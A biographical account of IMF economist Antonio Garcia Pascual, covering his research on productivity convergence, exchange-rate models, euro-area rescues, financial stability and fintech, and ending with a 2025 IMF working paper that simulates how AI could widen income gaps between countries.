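# Antonio Garcia Pascual: an economist's career and his path to IMF research on artificial intelligence

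## Education and early research on exchange rates and productivity gaps

Antonio Garcia Pascual is an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In April 2025 he and six co-authors published an IMF working paper, *The Global Impact of AI: Mind the Gap*, in which they find that artificial intelligence will widen income gaps between countries. His early publications are about why some countries stay more productive than others and what moves exchange rates.

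Much of the public information about his career comes from an undated IMF author profile, *Antonio Garcia Pascual*. Dates for his papers come mainly from RePEc's *Antonio Garcia Pascual*, his entry in a shared online index of economics research. The index is incomplete and omits a paper he wrote alone in 2000. The papers' bylines show where he worked when each one came out.

An IMF working paper is research in progress and represents only the views of its named authors. Cheung, Chinn and Garcia Pascual's *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Nineties* (2004) came out in the same series as the AI paper, and on its cover the IMF asks readers not to report the contents as the IMF's own views.

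### Degrees and teaching

Garcia Pascual earned a BA in economics at the Universidad Complutense de Madrid and an MA and a PhD in economics at the University of California, Santa Cruz, according to his IMF profile. He also taught international finance at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich. The profile gives no dates, and neither it nor his RePEc entry lists the title of his doctoral thesis.

Garcia Pascual's *Productivity Differences in OECD Countries* (2000), which is missing from RePEc, gives his address in July 2000 as the economics department in Munich. In a note on the cover, he mentions an earlier version in the Santa Cruz working paper series and thanks Yin-Wong Cheung, a Santa Cruz economist who became his regular co-author. Judging from the bylines, he probably began this research as a doctoral student and had left Santa Cruz by mid-2000. By March 2004 his address was the IMF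 in Washington, though Cheung and colleagues still listed him under both Munich and the IMF in July 2005.

### Convergence in income and productivity

Output convergence means that differences in income per person between countries narrow over time. For example, a country with half the income per person of the United States would reach about 61% of the American level after ten years if its income per person grew by 4% a year while the American figure grew by 2%.

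Growth theorists disagree about whether income gaps between countries should close over time. In the standard neoclassical model, countries with similar productivity, saving and population growth end up with similar incomes. In the endogenous growth models of the early 1990s, growth depends on conditions particular to each country, so a gap can last indefinitely. In *Testing for Output Convergence*, Cheung and Garcia-Pascual (2004) asked which kind of model fits the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Italy, the United Kingdom and Canada). They circulated a first version in 2000.

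They counted two countries as converging if the long-run forecasts of their incomes per person were the same. They tested whether each country's income relative to that of the United States was stationary, meaning that it returns to a stable path after a shock. If the series instead has a "unit root", shocks have permanent effects and the gap can drift without limit. Their tests require less than catching up because they allow for a constant difference, so two countries on parallel paths can pass even if one stays poorer.

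A statistical test retains its null hypothesis unless the data contradict it. Most earlier researchers using time series had taken "no convergence" as the null. If such a test has low power, meaning a small chance of rejecting a false null, it will often miss convergence that exists. Cheung and Garcia-Pascual therefore ran some tests with no convergence as the null and others with convergence as the null.

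In country-by-country tests on annual data for 1950 to 1992, only Germany's gap with the United States looked stationary. Two tests that pooled the countries failed to reject the hypothesis of no convergence, with p-values of 27% and 75%, where economists usually want less than 5% or 10%. Two other tests, which took convergence as the starting hypothesis, failed to reject it too (38% and 45%). The authors concluded that the postwar data probably held too little information to settle the matter. On a longer series, for 1885 to 1994, both pooled tests rejected no convergence, while convergence was not rejected. In a further test on individual countries, only Japan showed no convergence with the United States.

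In simulations where incomes did converge, the paper's pooled tests detected convergence 89% and 96% of the time, even with a sample as short as the postwar one, so low power is a poor explanation for their postwar results. The tests that took convergence as their null hypothesis were weak. On artificial data without convergence, they rejected convergence less than 5% of the time in the postwar sample and only 10% and 17% of the time in the longer one, so their failure to reject it in the real data is very weak evidence that incomes converged. The paper's best evidence is its rejection of no convergence over 110 years, but that result covers seven countries that were all rich by the end of the period, and selecting such countries favours a finding of convergence.

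Income per person depends partly on how much equipment people have to work with. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. If two bakeries have the same number of bakers and ovens, and one produces 1,100 loaves a day while the other produces 1,000, the first has 10% higher TFP. In his 2000 paper Garcia Pascual used a standard formula for this:

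Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α)

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital and α is labour's share of income, which was close to 70% in most of his sectors. A is total factor productivity (TFP), which he calculated as the part of output that labour and capital did not explain.

Garcia Pascual compared 13 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, across six sectors from 1970 to 1991. He found evidence of convergence in agriculture, in construction, and in transport and communications, but none in manufacturing, utilities, social and personal services, or the economy as a whole. The construction result holds when he measures gaps from the country that led at the start of the period, but not when he measures them from the country with the highest average. Because he had only 22 annual observations per country, he warned against reading much into tests on single countries and pooled the data.

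The manufacturing result is interesting because factories in rich countries can buy much the same machines. Garcia Pascual discussed two explanations from other economists. One was that countries specialise in different kinds of manufacturing, so their productivity need not become equal. The other came from Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti, who argued that the leading countries develop technologies suited to their own skilled workers, and that countries with fewer such workers benefit less from those technologies. If they are right, productivity should converge in low-technology and high-technology sectors but not in those in between, which roughly matches Garcia Pascual's results. He noted that the supply of skills varied a good deal even among rich countries. In 1991, 47% of Italians aged 25 to 34 had completed secondary education, compared with 86% of Americans of the same age.

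He and Cheung then studied why productivity gaps last longer in some cases than in others. Their paper, *Market Structure, Technology Spillovers, and Persistence in Productivity Differentials* (2001), covered 11 manufacturing industries in 17 OECD countries from 1970 to 1995. Speeds of convergence varied widely. Gaps were more persistent where firms charged higher prices relative to their costs and where countries traded similar products with each other (cars for cars, say), both of which they treated as signs of monopolistic behaviour. Convergence also seemed to be faster with more human capital (the education and skills of the workforce) and slower with more government spending.

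Their measures of technology diffusion had no consistently significant effect. These measures were indirect and could have missed a real effect, so the result does not show that technology fails to spread between countries. But it gives little support to the idea that spillovers alone close productivity gaps. The paper, published in a journal in 2004, is the closest of his early works in subject to the 2025 paper, since both are about how a technology affects differences between countries.

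### Exchange rate models against a random walk

Economic theory also links productivity gaps to exchange rates through the Balassa-Samuelson effect. When productivity grows faster in a country's traded sectors than in its non-traded ones, its goods and services tend to become more expensive relative to those abroad, which is a rise in its real exchange rate. For example, if a country's car factories become twice as productive, factory wages rise, and barbershops must pay more too or lose barbers to better-paid work. Barbers cut no more hair per hour than before, so the price of a haircut rises, and the country becomes more expensive relative to its trading partners.

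By 2001 economists were using productivity to explain the movements of the euro against the dollar. Nobody had tested whether these newer models could forecast better than a random walk, which predicts that the future exchange rate will equal today's. Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff had applied that test to an earlier generation of models in 1983. Garcia Pascual and Cheung, with Menzie Chinn of the University of Wisconsin, ran it on five models in *Empirical exchange rate models of the nineties* (2005), which they first circulated in 2002. It is Garcia Pascual's most cited work, with 547 citations in RePEc's *Details about Antonio Garcia Pascual* against 31 for the article on output convergence.

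Their productivity model has this form:

s = b₀ + b₁m + b₂y + b₃i + b₄z + u

Here s is the logarithm of the exchange rate, m, y, i and z are the differences between the two countries in money supply, output, interest rates and productivity, and u is the error term. Productivity is output per employee in the whole economy. This is a rough proxy for the Balassa-Samuelson mechanism, which depends on the difference in productivity between traded and non-traded sectors. It also measures labour productivity rather than TFP.

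Garcia Pascual and his co-authors used quarterly data from 1973 to 2000 for the Canadian dollar, pound, German mark, Swiss franc and yen against the US dollar. They estimated the models on a stretch of data, forecast one, four and 20 quarters ahead, then moved the stretch forward by a quarter and repeated this. They did so for two forecast periods, one starting in 1983 and the other in 1987, and with two versions of the equations. The "error correction" version starts from the distance between the exchange rate and its estimated long-run level. The "first-difference" version relates changes in the exchange rate to changes in the other variables. For this version, they used the actual future values of those variables, which no real forecaster would have.

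The main measure was the mean squared error, the average of the squared forecast errors. Cheung and colleagues compared each model's error with that of the random walk across 216 combinations of model, currency, horizon and period. The difference was not statistically significant in 151 of them. The random walk was significantly better in 63, and an economic model was significantly better in two. Both were one-quarter forecasts of the mark from the composite model, which blended several theories, in its first-difference version, which used information not yet available at the time of the forecast. The productivity model never significantly beat the random walk.

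The models did better at predicting only whether a currency would rise or fall. Of the 216 sets of forecasts, 50 were right significantly more often than a coin toss and 23 significantly less often. Luck alone would produce about 22 significant results of either kind.

| Model | What moves the exchange rate | Sets of forecasts that beat a coin toss on direction |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing power parity | Differences in price levels | 18 of 30 |
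| Sticky-price monetary | Money, output, interest rates and inflation | 10 of 60 |
| Productivity | Money, output, interest rates and productivity | 8 of 60 |
| Composite | Prices, real interest rates, government debt, terms of trade and foreign assets | 9 of 36 |
| Interest rate parity | Differences in interest rates | 5 of 30 |

Purchasing power parity, the oldest idea in the table, did best. It holds that exchange rates offset differences in inflation, and it works slowly. For the Canadian dollar, from 1987 on, it gave the right direction in 94% of the five-year forecasts, but its mean squared error was 57% larger than the random walk's. The 94% is also less impressive than it looks, because it comes from 36 forecasts made only a quarter apart, which overlap heavily and mostly describe the same few swings in the currency. The formula for statistical significance treats them as independent.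 Since 22 of the 50 successes on direction were at this horizon, the total probably overstates how well the models did.

A third criterion required only that forecasts move one for one with the exchange rate in the long run, and about 9% of the forecast series met it. The authors answered the question in the paper's full title, whether any of the models are "fit to survive", with "a bold 'perhaps'". A model that worked for one currency often failed for another, and good results in one period did not carry over to the next.

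Twelve years later they tried again, with Yi Zhang of the University of Wisconsin as a fourth author. *Exchange rate prediction redux* (Cheung, Chinn and colleagues, 2019), first released as a working paper in 2017, added models from the intervening years. One used the Taylor rule, a formula that links a central bank's interest rate to inflation and output. Another used the yield curve, the pattern of interest rates on short-term and long-term debt. The paper also added measures of risk and liquidity, and "shadow" interest rates, which estimate how loose monetary policy is when the official rate is stuck near zero. Chinn showed three forecast periods instead of the original two in his Econbrowser post on the paper, *Exchange Rate Prediction Redux*.

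The results hardly changed. Cheung and colleagues found that no model consistently beat the random walk on mean squared error, though purchasing power parity did "fairly well" and some models again predicted direction better than chance. By the November 2016 draft, Garcia Pascual's affiliation had changed to Barclays, the British bank.

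## The IMF, Barclays and the return to the IMF, to 2023

Garcia Pascual did much of his exchange-rate research while working in policy and banking. His first period at the IMF had begun by March 2004. He was a senior economist in the Monetary and Capital Markets Department, which works on financial systems, and in the Western Hemisphere Department, which covers the Americas. He also represented the IMF on the research task force of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, and was the IMF's resident adviser at Russia's central bank. His IMF profile lists these posts without dates.

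He then spent ten years at Barclays in London, where he became a managing director and chief European economist. Garcia Pascual and Ghezzi (2011), in *The Greek Crisis*, gave their address in November 2011 as Barclays Capital, the bank's investment arm. By September 2021 Garcia Pascual was writing for the IMF's blog, so his decade at Barclays probably ran from about 2010 to about 2020. He probably wasn't chief European economist throughout, because Julian Callow had that title in late 2010, when Risk.net published *Eurozone faces “intractable” problems, says BarCap economist*. A Spanish book on the euro crisis by Fernández Méndez de Andés, Toribio and colleagues (2012), which went to press in December 2011, lists Garcia Pascual only under "Economic Research, Barclays Capital".

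He was also a visiting scholar at SAIS, the international affairs school of Johns Hopkins University, and a board member at EsadeEcPol, a policy centre at the Spanish university Esade. EsadeEcPol's page *Antonio García Pascual* lists both roles. The page is undated, but all his articles on it are from March to May 2020.

When he returned to the IMF, he joined the Global Markets Analysis Division, which is responsible for the Global Financial Stability Report (GFSR), the IMF's twice-yearly assessment of risks in the world's financial system. His profile lists him as the division's deputy chief, again without a date.

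### Euro area rescues, 2011 and 2020

Greece had turned to the European Union (EU) and the IMF for a €110 billion rescue in May 2010. By late 2011 Garcia Pascual and Piero Ghezzi, a Barclays colleague, thought that the programme had failed and that austerity alone could not make the country solvent. They used a standard formula for the budget balance that keeps debt steady as a share of the economy:

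b = (r − g) / (1 + g) × d

Here b is the required budget balance before interest payments, r is the interest rate on the debt, g is the growth rate of GDP in money terms, and d is the debt. Both b and d are shares of GDP. Greek debt was heading above 160% of GDP. The authors assumed growth of 3% a year and thought Greece could realistically reach a surplus of 2% to 3%. An interest rate of 4.6% would require a surplus of about 2.5%, which was within that range, but they considered that rate unrealistically low. At 6%, the required surplus would be about 4.7%.

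Garcia Pascual and Ghezzi therefore wanted creditors to write off part of the debt. They calculated that a cut of about 61% in 2012, with a lasting surplus of 2.5%, would bring debt down to 60% of GDP by 2050. Without a cut, Greece would need a surplus of 7.9%. They also criticised the programme, which Garcia Pascual's former employer had helped to design, for optimistically assuming that Greece could borrow from markets again in the first half of 2012.

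They still thought Greece would do better inside the euro than outside it, although membership ruled out a devaluation. The country's real exchange rate, measured by labour costs, had risen by 40% since 2001, so it would have to regain competitiveness through wage restraint and economic reform.

Garcia Pascual wrote about European rescues again during the pandemic. In March 2020 he, Aitor Erce and Toni Roldán argued that the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, should help Spain, because most member states would need European support. In May he, Erce and Giancarlo Corsetti argued against financing the EU's recovery fund with perpetual bonds, which pay interest for ever without ever repaying the sum borrowed. According to the summary on EsadeEcPol's site, they wanted the EU to use its borrowing and lending capacities as separate instruments. The EU could then, for example,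 make very long loans to a country without selling equally long bonds.

### Why investors rush to leave a fund

Garcia Pascual, Singh and Surti led a team of IMF staff in the study *Investment Funds and Financial Stability* (2021), which examined funds that let investors withdraw their money on any day. Banks make the same promise to depositors, but they can borrow from the central bank in an emergency, and deposit insurance gives their customers less reason to panic. Funds generally have neither protection. This matters little when a fund holds shares in large companies or the government bonds of rich countries, which are easy to sell. After the 2008 financial crisis, however, funds offered investors more corporate bonds, property and emerging-market debt, which can be hard to sell when markets are under stress.

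The danger is that investors who leave early get more than those who stay. Suppose a fund has 100 shares worth $1 each, backed by $10 in cash and $90 in bonds. Twenty investors with one share each withdraw at $1. The fund pays out its cash and must raise another $10 by selling bonds. If buyers demand a 10% discount, it has to sell bonds worth $11.11. The other 80 shares are then backed by $78.89 of bonds, or about 98.6 cents each, even at the old bond price. If 50 investors leave instead, each remaining share is worth about 91 cents. Investors therefore have a stronger reason to leave first when they expect more people to leave. The fund's sales also push down prices for everyone else who holds the same bonds.

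In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors pulled money out of money market funds that held private short-term debt and out of funds that held risky corporate bonds and property. Even US government bonds became hard to sell. The pressure on money market funds eased only after the Federal Reserve announced emergency lending and asset purchases. At some of these funds, a safeguard had increased withdrawals. Investors feared that a fund would block withdrawals if its liquid assets fell below a set threshold, and because they could watch those assets in real time, they had more reason to leave as the fund approached the threshold.

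Garcia Pascual and colleagues also looked at weekly data from September 2012 onwards. In weeks of unusually high market volatility, withdrawals of 1% of assets from emerging-market bond funds coincided with a fall of about 2% in the funds' value. The pattern fits their account but cannot establish it, because falling prices also make investors withdraw.

To reduce the advantage of leaving first, they recommended swing pricing, under which a fund pays departing investors less when withdrawals are heavy. In the example above, the fund could pay the 20 departing investors 95 cents a share. It would then need to sell only $10 worth of bonds, for $9, and each remaining share would still be worth $1.

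They also proposed a "waterfall" of tools to use as stress increased. A money market fund would start with larger reserves of liquid assets. If those were not enough, it would lock in part of each investor's holding for a minimum period, then pay large institutions in securities instead of cash, and suspend withdrawals only as a last resort. The last step could revive the fear of gates described in their account of March 2020, so they wanted to separate the decision to suspend withdrawals from any threshold that investors could see. Central banks would step in only in extreme cases, since funds that count on a rescue have less reason to be careful.

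The authors accepted that larger reserves would reduce returns for some investors. They expected the gains from calmer markets to outweigh such costs.

### Fintech: digital banks, mortgages and crypto lending

Garcia Pascual was the lead author, among 11, of a chapter on fintech (technological innovation in financial activities) in the April 2022 GFSR. The chapter, *The Rapid Growth of Fintech* (Abad, Bains and colleagues, 2022), studied three cases in which new firms or computer programs compete with banks.

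Digital banks, or neobanks, have no branches and serve customers mainly through mobile apps. The paper compares 37 of them with 640 traditional banks in 18 economies. The neobanks' customers tended to be younger and poorer, and more of their loans had no collateral. Despite this riskier lending, their loans earned only about as much as those of traditional banks, and their reserves against losses were smaller relative to the risks they took. They made up for not earning more on loans with riskier investments in securities. They also held less cash and other liquid assets for each dollar of deposits, although their customers were probably quicker to move their money.

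The neobanks had higher costs than traditional banks relative to the business they did, despite having no branches. The authors attributed this to marketing, compliance or both. Only a few neobanks made a profit. Some of these problems may ease as neobanks get older. The cost gap was smaller for those founded before 2010, and neobanks in emerging markets, which included more of the older ones, did better overall.

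The second case was the US mortgage market, where Abad and colleagues had data on more than 100 million loans made from 2007 to 2020. Fintech lenders processed applications about 20% faster than others, according to earlier research they cited. To measure the pressure on each bank, they calculated how much market share fintech lenders had gained in the postal areas where it operated. A gain of one percentage point was associated with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in the bank's ratio of mortgage interest income to equity, which had a median of 16.8%.

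Banks that spent more on IT earned more from mortgages, and the authors concluded that adopting technology protects banks, but their figures support this only weakly. To make up for the lost 0.4% of equity, a bank had to spend about 3.7% of equity more on IT, roughly nine times the loss. IT has other uses, but the extra spending would not pay for itself through mortgage income alone. The authors also found no evidence that IT spending weakened the effect of competition. Banks' share of mortgage lending did not fall significantly over the period.

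The third case was decentralised finance (DeFi), in which programs take deposits and make loans without a bank. The programs run on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions. Borrowers must post crypto assets as collateral. A user who deposits $1,000 of the cryptocurrency ether on a platform with an 80% limit can borrow up to $800. If the user borrows $600, the loan breaches the limit once the ether is worth less than $750. Someone else can then repay the debt and take the collateral, with a bonus.

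More than 90% of lending was in stablecoins, crypto assets that aim to hold a steady value, while 75% of collateral was in volatile assets. The authors estimated that an average loan had a 24% chance of a forced sale within a year, with an expected loss of about 0.9%. Their model drew on a period of rising crypto prices, which may have made crypto-backed loans look safer than they were.

On average, fewer than ten accounts supplied half of the deposits for a crypto asset, so a single large withdrawal could leave a platform short. After a cyberattack, platforms typically lost about 30% of their deposits to theft or withdrawals. DeFi had lower costs than banks, partly because it had no staff to pay and no regulations to follow, but it earned too little on its loans to cover their risks. The cost comparison covered only two platforms, Aave and Compound.

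They recommended that regulators watch banks that are slow to adopt technology and require neobanks to hold more capital and liquid assets. DeFi is harder to regulate because no company is in charge, so they suggested starting with the firms it depends on, such as stablecoin issuers and crypto exchanges.

The chapter is the earliest known study of a new technology's economic effects that Garcia Pascual led, but it barely covers AI. The main text mentions AI once, in a list of technologies that neobanks use to set themselves apart, along with cloud computing, big data and application programming interfaces (which let programs exchange data). It does not mention machine learning. The chapter lists credit scoring among the services that fintech firms offer, but it does not discuss AI's role in credit scoring or estimate AI's effect on any of its results.

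### Nonbanks and the limits of central bank help

A year later Garcia Pascual and Thomas Piontek led the team for a GFSR chapter on nonbank financial intermediaries, firms such as investment funds, pension funds and insurers that provide finance without being banks. *Nonbank Financial Intermediaries* (2023) puts their share of global financial assets at nearly 50%, up from about 40% around the financial crisis. The chapter extends the 2021 analysis of withdrawals to the risks from borrowing and from links between institutions.

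The main example is the British pension fund crisis of September 2022. Many of these funds had promised fixed pensions decades ahead. They held government bonds, known as gilts, to protect themselves against changes in interest rates and inflation, and increased their exposure with borrowing and derivatives. Suppose a fund has £100 of its own money, borrows £200 and holds £300 of gilts. If gilt prices fall by 10%, it loses £30 and has £270 of gilts against £70 of its own money. It must find new cash or sell £60 of gilts to return to its original ratio of gilts to its own money.

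When worries about the government's budget pushed gilt prices down sharply, many funds had to sell at once, which pushed prices down further. Pension funds owned more than half of the gilts at some long maturities, so few other holders could absorb the sales. Regulators had tested the funds against a much smaller rise in interest rates than the one that occurred.

The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying gilts for a short period from 28 September. The funds were mainly short of cash. Higher interest rates improved their long-term finances by reducing the present value of future pensions.

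In Korea, the trouble came from nonbank lenders funding three- to five-year loans to property projects partly by selling securities that fell due within a year. After a default in October 2022, the gap between interest rates on companies' short-term debt and on debt that investors saw as risk-free rose to 2.2 percentage points, the highest since the financial crisis. The authorities responded by providing liquidity and credit guarantees and buying assets.

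The other two case studies are about risks that had not yet caused a crisis on this scale. Commodity-trading firms rely on short-term debt and can face sudden demands for cash on their derivatives, but regulators supervise them less closely than financial firms. Private credit funds, which lend directly to companies, are less vulnerable to a run because investors commit their money for years. They had about $1.4 trillion in loans outstanding in 2022, but outsiders had little information about the quality of those loans. The four cases were chosen to illustrate the danger, so they show how stress can spread but not how often it does.

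In *Nonbank Financial Sector Vulnerabilities Surface as Financial Conditions Tighten*, Garcia Pascual, Natalucci and Piontek (2023) explained that central banks can calm markets by cutting interest rates or buying assets when inflation is low, but that the same steps can make inflation worse when it is already high. Garcia Pascual and his coauthors therefore wanted central banks to keep any support temporary and aim it at the part of the market in trouble. A single important firm could get an emergency loan, but only against full collateral, at a high interest rate and with closer supervision. Regular access to central bank lending would be rare and limited to well-regulated firms.

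Better supervision would come before any of this, but regulators often lacked the information they needed to supervise well. They learned how large the positions of Archegos, a private investment firm, were only after it failed.

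## The 2025 paper on AI and what followed

The IMF published *The Global Impact of AI* as Working Paper 25/76 on 11 April 2025, two years after the chapter on nonbanks. Garcia Pascual wrote it with six IMF colleagues: Eugenio Cerutti, Giovanni Melina, Yosuke Kido, Longji Li, Philippe Wingender and Marina M. Tavares. They simulated how much AI could raise output in different parts of the world over ten years.

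### Garcia Pascual's part in the paper

There is no known public account of how Garcia Pascual joined the project or what he contributed. The authors do not say who did what, and the cover lists them alphabetically rather than by contribution. The paper came from the Strategy, Policy and Review Department and the Research Department. His undated IMF profile places him in the Global Markets Analysis Division of a third department, Monetary and Capital Markets. He may have worked on the paper from there or have moved by then. In May 2025 the seven authors summarised their findings in a column for the website VoxEU, *The global impact of AI*. A reprint gives Garcia Pascual's title as deputy division chief but does not name the division.

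Some of his co-authors had a clearer connection to the subject. Li, Melina and Tavares had helped write a 2024 IMF study of AI and jobs, which supplied the new paper's measures of AI exposure and preparedness. Wingender had already worked with the paper's model of the world economy. The part about exchange rates is closest to Garcia Pascual's earlier research, but the paper cites none of his work with Cheung, so the overlap is weak evidence that he wrote that part.

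### How AI raises productivity in each country

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) began with three things that affect how much a country gains from AI.

AI exposure is how far AI can affect the tasks in a country's jobs and industries. The paper uses a 2021 index that scores occupations by how much AI's abilities overlap with those each job requires. A job counts as highly exposed if its score is above the median, and a sector's exposure is the share of its workers in such jobs. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed, compared with 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries.

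The IMF's AI preparedness index measures how ready a country is to adopt AI. It gives equal weight to four areas: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Singapore scores 0.80, the United States 0.77, China 0.64 and Nigeria 0.34.

AI access is a country's ability to obtain the hardware, data, technology and partnerships that AI needs. The authors assumed values for it rather than measuring it, using 1 for unrestricted access and 0.5 in a scenario where some countries face restrictions.

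They combined the three in a formula for the rise in total factor productivity (TFP):

G = G_b × (P × E) / (P_b × E_b) × A

G is a country's productivity gain from AI, P its preparedness, E its exposure and A its access. The letter b marks the benchmark country, the United Kingdom. The authors then divided each country's gain among its sectors in proportion to their exposure.

For example, in services sold mostly domestically, such as education and healthcare, exposure is 0.67 in the United States and 0.43 in China. Multiplying by preparedness gives about 0.52 for the United States and 0.28 for China, so with full access China's productivity gain is about 53% of the American one. If AI raised American productivity in these services by 4%, it would raise China's by about 2.1%. Even if China matched American preparedness, its gain would be only 64% of the American one, because fewer of its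 workers are in exposed jobs. Low-income countries, with preparedness of about 0.38 and exposure of 0.47, would get about a third of the American gain, or a sixth with restricted access.

The authors assumed that gains are proportional to preparedness and exposure. They did not estimate this relationship from data on how AI had affected productivity. Since rich countries score higher on both, the assumption largely guarantees that they gain more. The simulations estimate how much more, after trade and investment have spread some of the gains.

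### The high and low scenarios

Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. Daron Acemoglu, whose theory of technology and skills Garcia Pascual had discussed in 2000, expects AI to raise American total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel have a median estimate of 6.8%. Both estimates multiply the share of work that AI could affect by the share of that work worth automating and by the saving in labour costs. Acemoglu uses 20%, 23% and 27%, while Aghion and Bunel use 60%, 50% and 40%, which gives about 1.2% and 12%. Multiplying these results by labour's share of costs, a little over half, reduces them to 0.7% and 6.8%.

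Cerutti and colleagues chose two values in between. In the low scenario, TFP rises over ten years by 1.3% in the United Kingdom and 1.5% in the United States. In the high scenario, it rises by 3.4% and 4.3%. For comparison, they cited an estimate that information technology added 0.47 percentage points a year to American TFP growth from 1995 to 2006. The high scenario for the United States implies a slightly smaller annual gain.

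The authors then put these gains into the IMF's Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal Model (GIMF), which simulates how households, firms, governments and central banks respond to a change in the economy. Their version has eight regions, each with three sectors:

- The non-tradable sector includes construction, shops, education and healthcare.
- The tradable sector includes farming, mining and most manufacturing.
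- The AI-intensive sector includes computers, pharmaceuticals, telecommunications, finance and professional services. Its output is also traded, and its firms buy from one another across borders.

When AI makes firms more productive, new equipment and buildings earn a higher return, so firms invest more and output rises by more than TFP. Households expect higher incomes and spend more, which pushes inflation up slightly at first and leads central banks to raise interest rates a little. Inflation falls later as supply catches up.

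### Results after ten years

In the high scenario, world TFP rises by 2.4% and world GDP by nearly 4%. In the low scenario the increases are 0.8% and 1.3%. These are differences from a world without the AI gains, not forecasts of total growth.

| Region | GDP gain, high scenario | GDP gain, low scenario |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
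| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and elsewhere | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging markets in Asia, including Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world, mainly low-income | 2.2% | 0.7% |

The paper's introduction gives the American gains as 5.6% and 1.9%, but the results section gives 5.4% and 1.8%, and the authors repeated the 5.4% in their column. The introduction also describes gains in advanced economies as up to twice those in low-income countries, while the abstract states that they could be more than double. The introduction's description fits the table better because the United States gains twice as much as the low-income group, and the other advanced economies gain 1.6 to 1.7 times as much.

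Every region is better off than it would be without AI, and income gaps widen only slightly compared with their existing size. In the high scenario, American income rises by about 2.6% relative to that of low-income countries, so a country with 5% of American income per person would fall to about 4.9%.

Restricted access would widen the gap. To model this, the authors halved the productivity gain in low-income countries and in all emerging markets except China, because geopolitics and export controls might keep advanced chips and data from them. The GDP gain in these countries fell by about one percentage point on average, leaving the American gain more than three times that of low-income countries. Emerging markets lost more than the poorest countries because they were better placed to use the technology. The halving is an assumption, so the result illustrates how much access could matter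 rather than estimating the effect of any actual export control. The authors also found reason for optimism in DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had reportedly trained an advanced model with less computing power than its rivals.

In another scenario, they raised each group's preparedness to the level of its best performer. Emerging Asia rose from 0.50 to 0.63 (Malaysia's score), other emerging markets from 0.50 to 0.59 (Chile's), and low-income countries from 0.38 to 0.48. By the formula, this increases their productivity gains by 18% to 26%. The gap narrows but does not close, partly because even 0.48 is far below the American score and partly because exposure does not change. Better schools and internet connections would probably also move people into office work over time, so this scenario may understate what reform could do.

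The authors advised countries with weak foundations to invest first in digital infrastructure and education, and better-prepared ones to work on innovation and regulation. They cited M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile payment system that reached people with no bank branch nearby, as an example of how a poorer country can overtake richer ones.

### Why the dollar might fall

The Balassa-Samuelson effect makes a country more expensive when its traded sectors improve fastest. Cerutti and colleagues found that AI could have the opposite effect, because it would greatly improve services that are mostly sold at home.

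If AI raises productivity by 4% in a country's clinics and schools and by 2% in its factories, competition for workers pushes up wages by about 2% in both. Clinics and schools can then charge about 2% less relative to factory goods. If nothing changes abroad, the country's real exchange rate falls, meaning it becomes cheaper relative to its trading partners. Garcia Pascual and his co-authors call this an "inverse" Balassa-Samuelson effect. In their simulations, the dollar falls modestly, most of all against the currencies of emerging markets and low-income countries. American exports become more competitive, which improves the current account by more than higher investment worsens it.

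The calibration supports this explanation less than it seems to. The AI-intensive sector is also traded and has the highest exposure. In the United States, the two traded sectors have a size-weighted average exposure of about 0.64, just below the non-tradable sector's 0.67. In low-income countries the difference is much larger, at about 0.31 against 0.47. The textbook mechanism alone would therefore make service prices fall further in low-income countries than in the United States, even allowing for lower preparedness. The dollar's fall in the model probably also depends on the assumption that American and foreign goods are imperfect substitutes. When the United States produces more, its goods have to become cheaper for foreigners to buy the extra output.

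Productivity models also have a poor record of predicting exchange rates, as Garcia Pascual had documented with Cheung and Chinn. The simulation identifies one of many pressures on the dollar.

### What the model leaves out

The authors describe their findings as "suggestive scenarios rather than definitive estimates" and name several simplifications.

The model does not explicitly include unemployment or allow for people leaving the workforce. If workers who lose their jobs to AI take years to find new ones, output will rise by less than the simulations suggest. The shortfall could be largest in rich countries, where more jobs are exposed to AI. This might narrow the gap between countries while making the transition harder within them.

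It also leaves out inequality within countries. The results would be the same if US GDP rose by 5.4% and most of the gain went to shareholders and highly paid staff. A 2.7% gain in a low-income country might not reach its poorest people. GIMF also does not include foreign ownership, so it cannot show AI profits going from one country to owners in another.

The pace of adoption is also an assumption. Firms may need to reorganise before AI makes them more productive, and the authors note that productivity initially slowed when factories moved from steam to electricity. A slow start everywhere would reduce the ten-year gains. If poorer countries started later than rich ones, the gap would be wider than in the baseline.

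The paper's model divides the world economy into only three sectors. It classes administrative and support services, including call centres, as non-tradable, although the Philippines and India sell such services abroad. The model would therefore miss export business that these countries could lose to AI. In manufacturing, the authors warn that measuring exposure by jobs may understate the benefits of combining AI with robots. This matters most for China, whose moderate gain depends on the low exposure of its factory workers.

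### Use of the paper and IMF statements since

Press coverage sometimes treated the paper as the IMF's official position. BOOM's *IMF Flags AI as a New Driver of Global Inequality*, an Indian news report, attributed the warning about chips, data and infrastructure to the IMF, though working papers represent only their authors' views.

Melina presented the paper on 10 December 2025 at the *Workshop on Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, which the IMF organised with EconTAI, a research group directed by the economist Anton Korinek. The agenda lists Garcia Pascual only as a co-author. The second day was a closed scenario-planning exercise. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI*, an IMF note on that exercise, thanks Cerutti for comments.

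The VoxEU column is Garcia Pascual's latest known work on AI. His RePEc entry omits the 2025 working paper, so it could also be missing later work. Neither the paper nor the column is about AI safety in the sense of preventing AI systems from causing harm.

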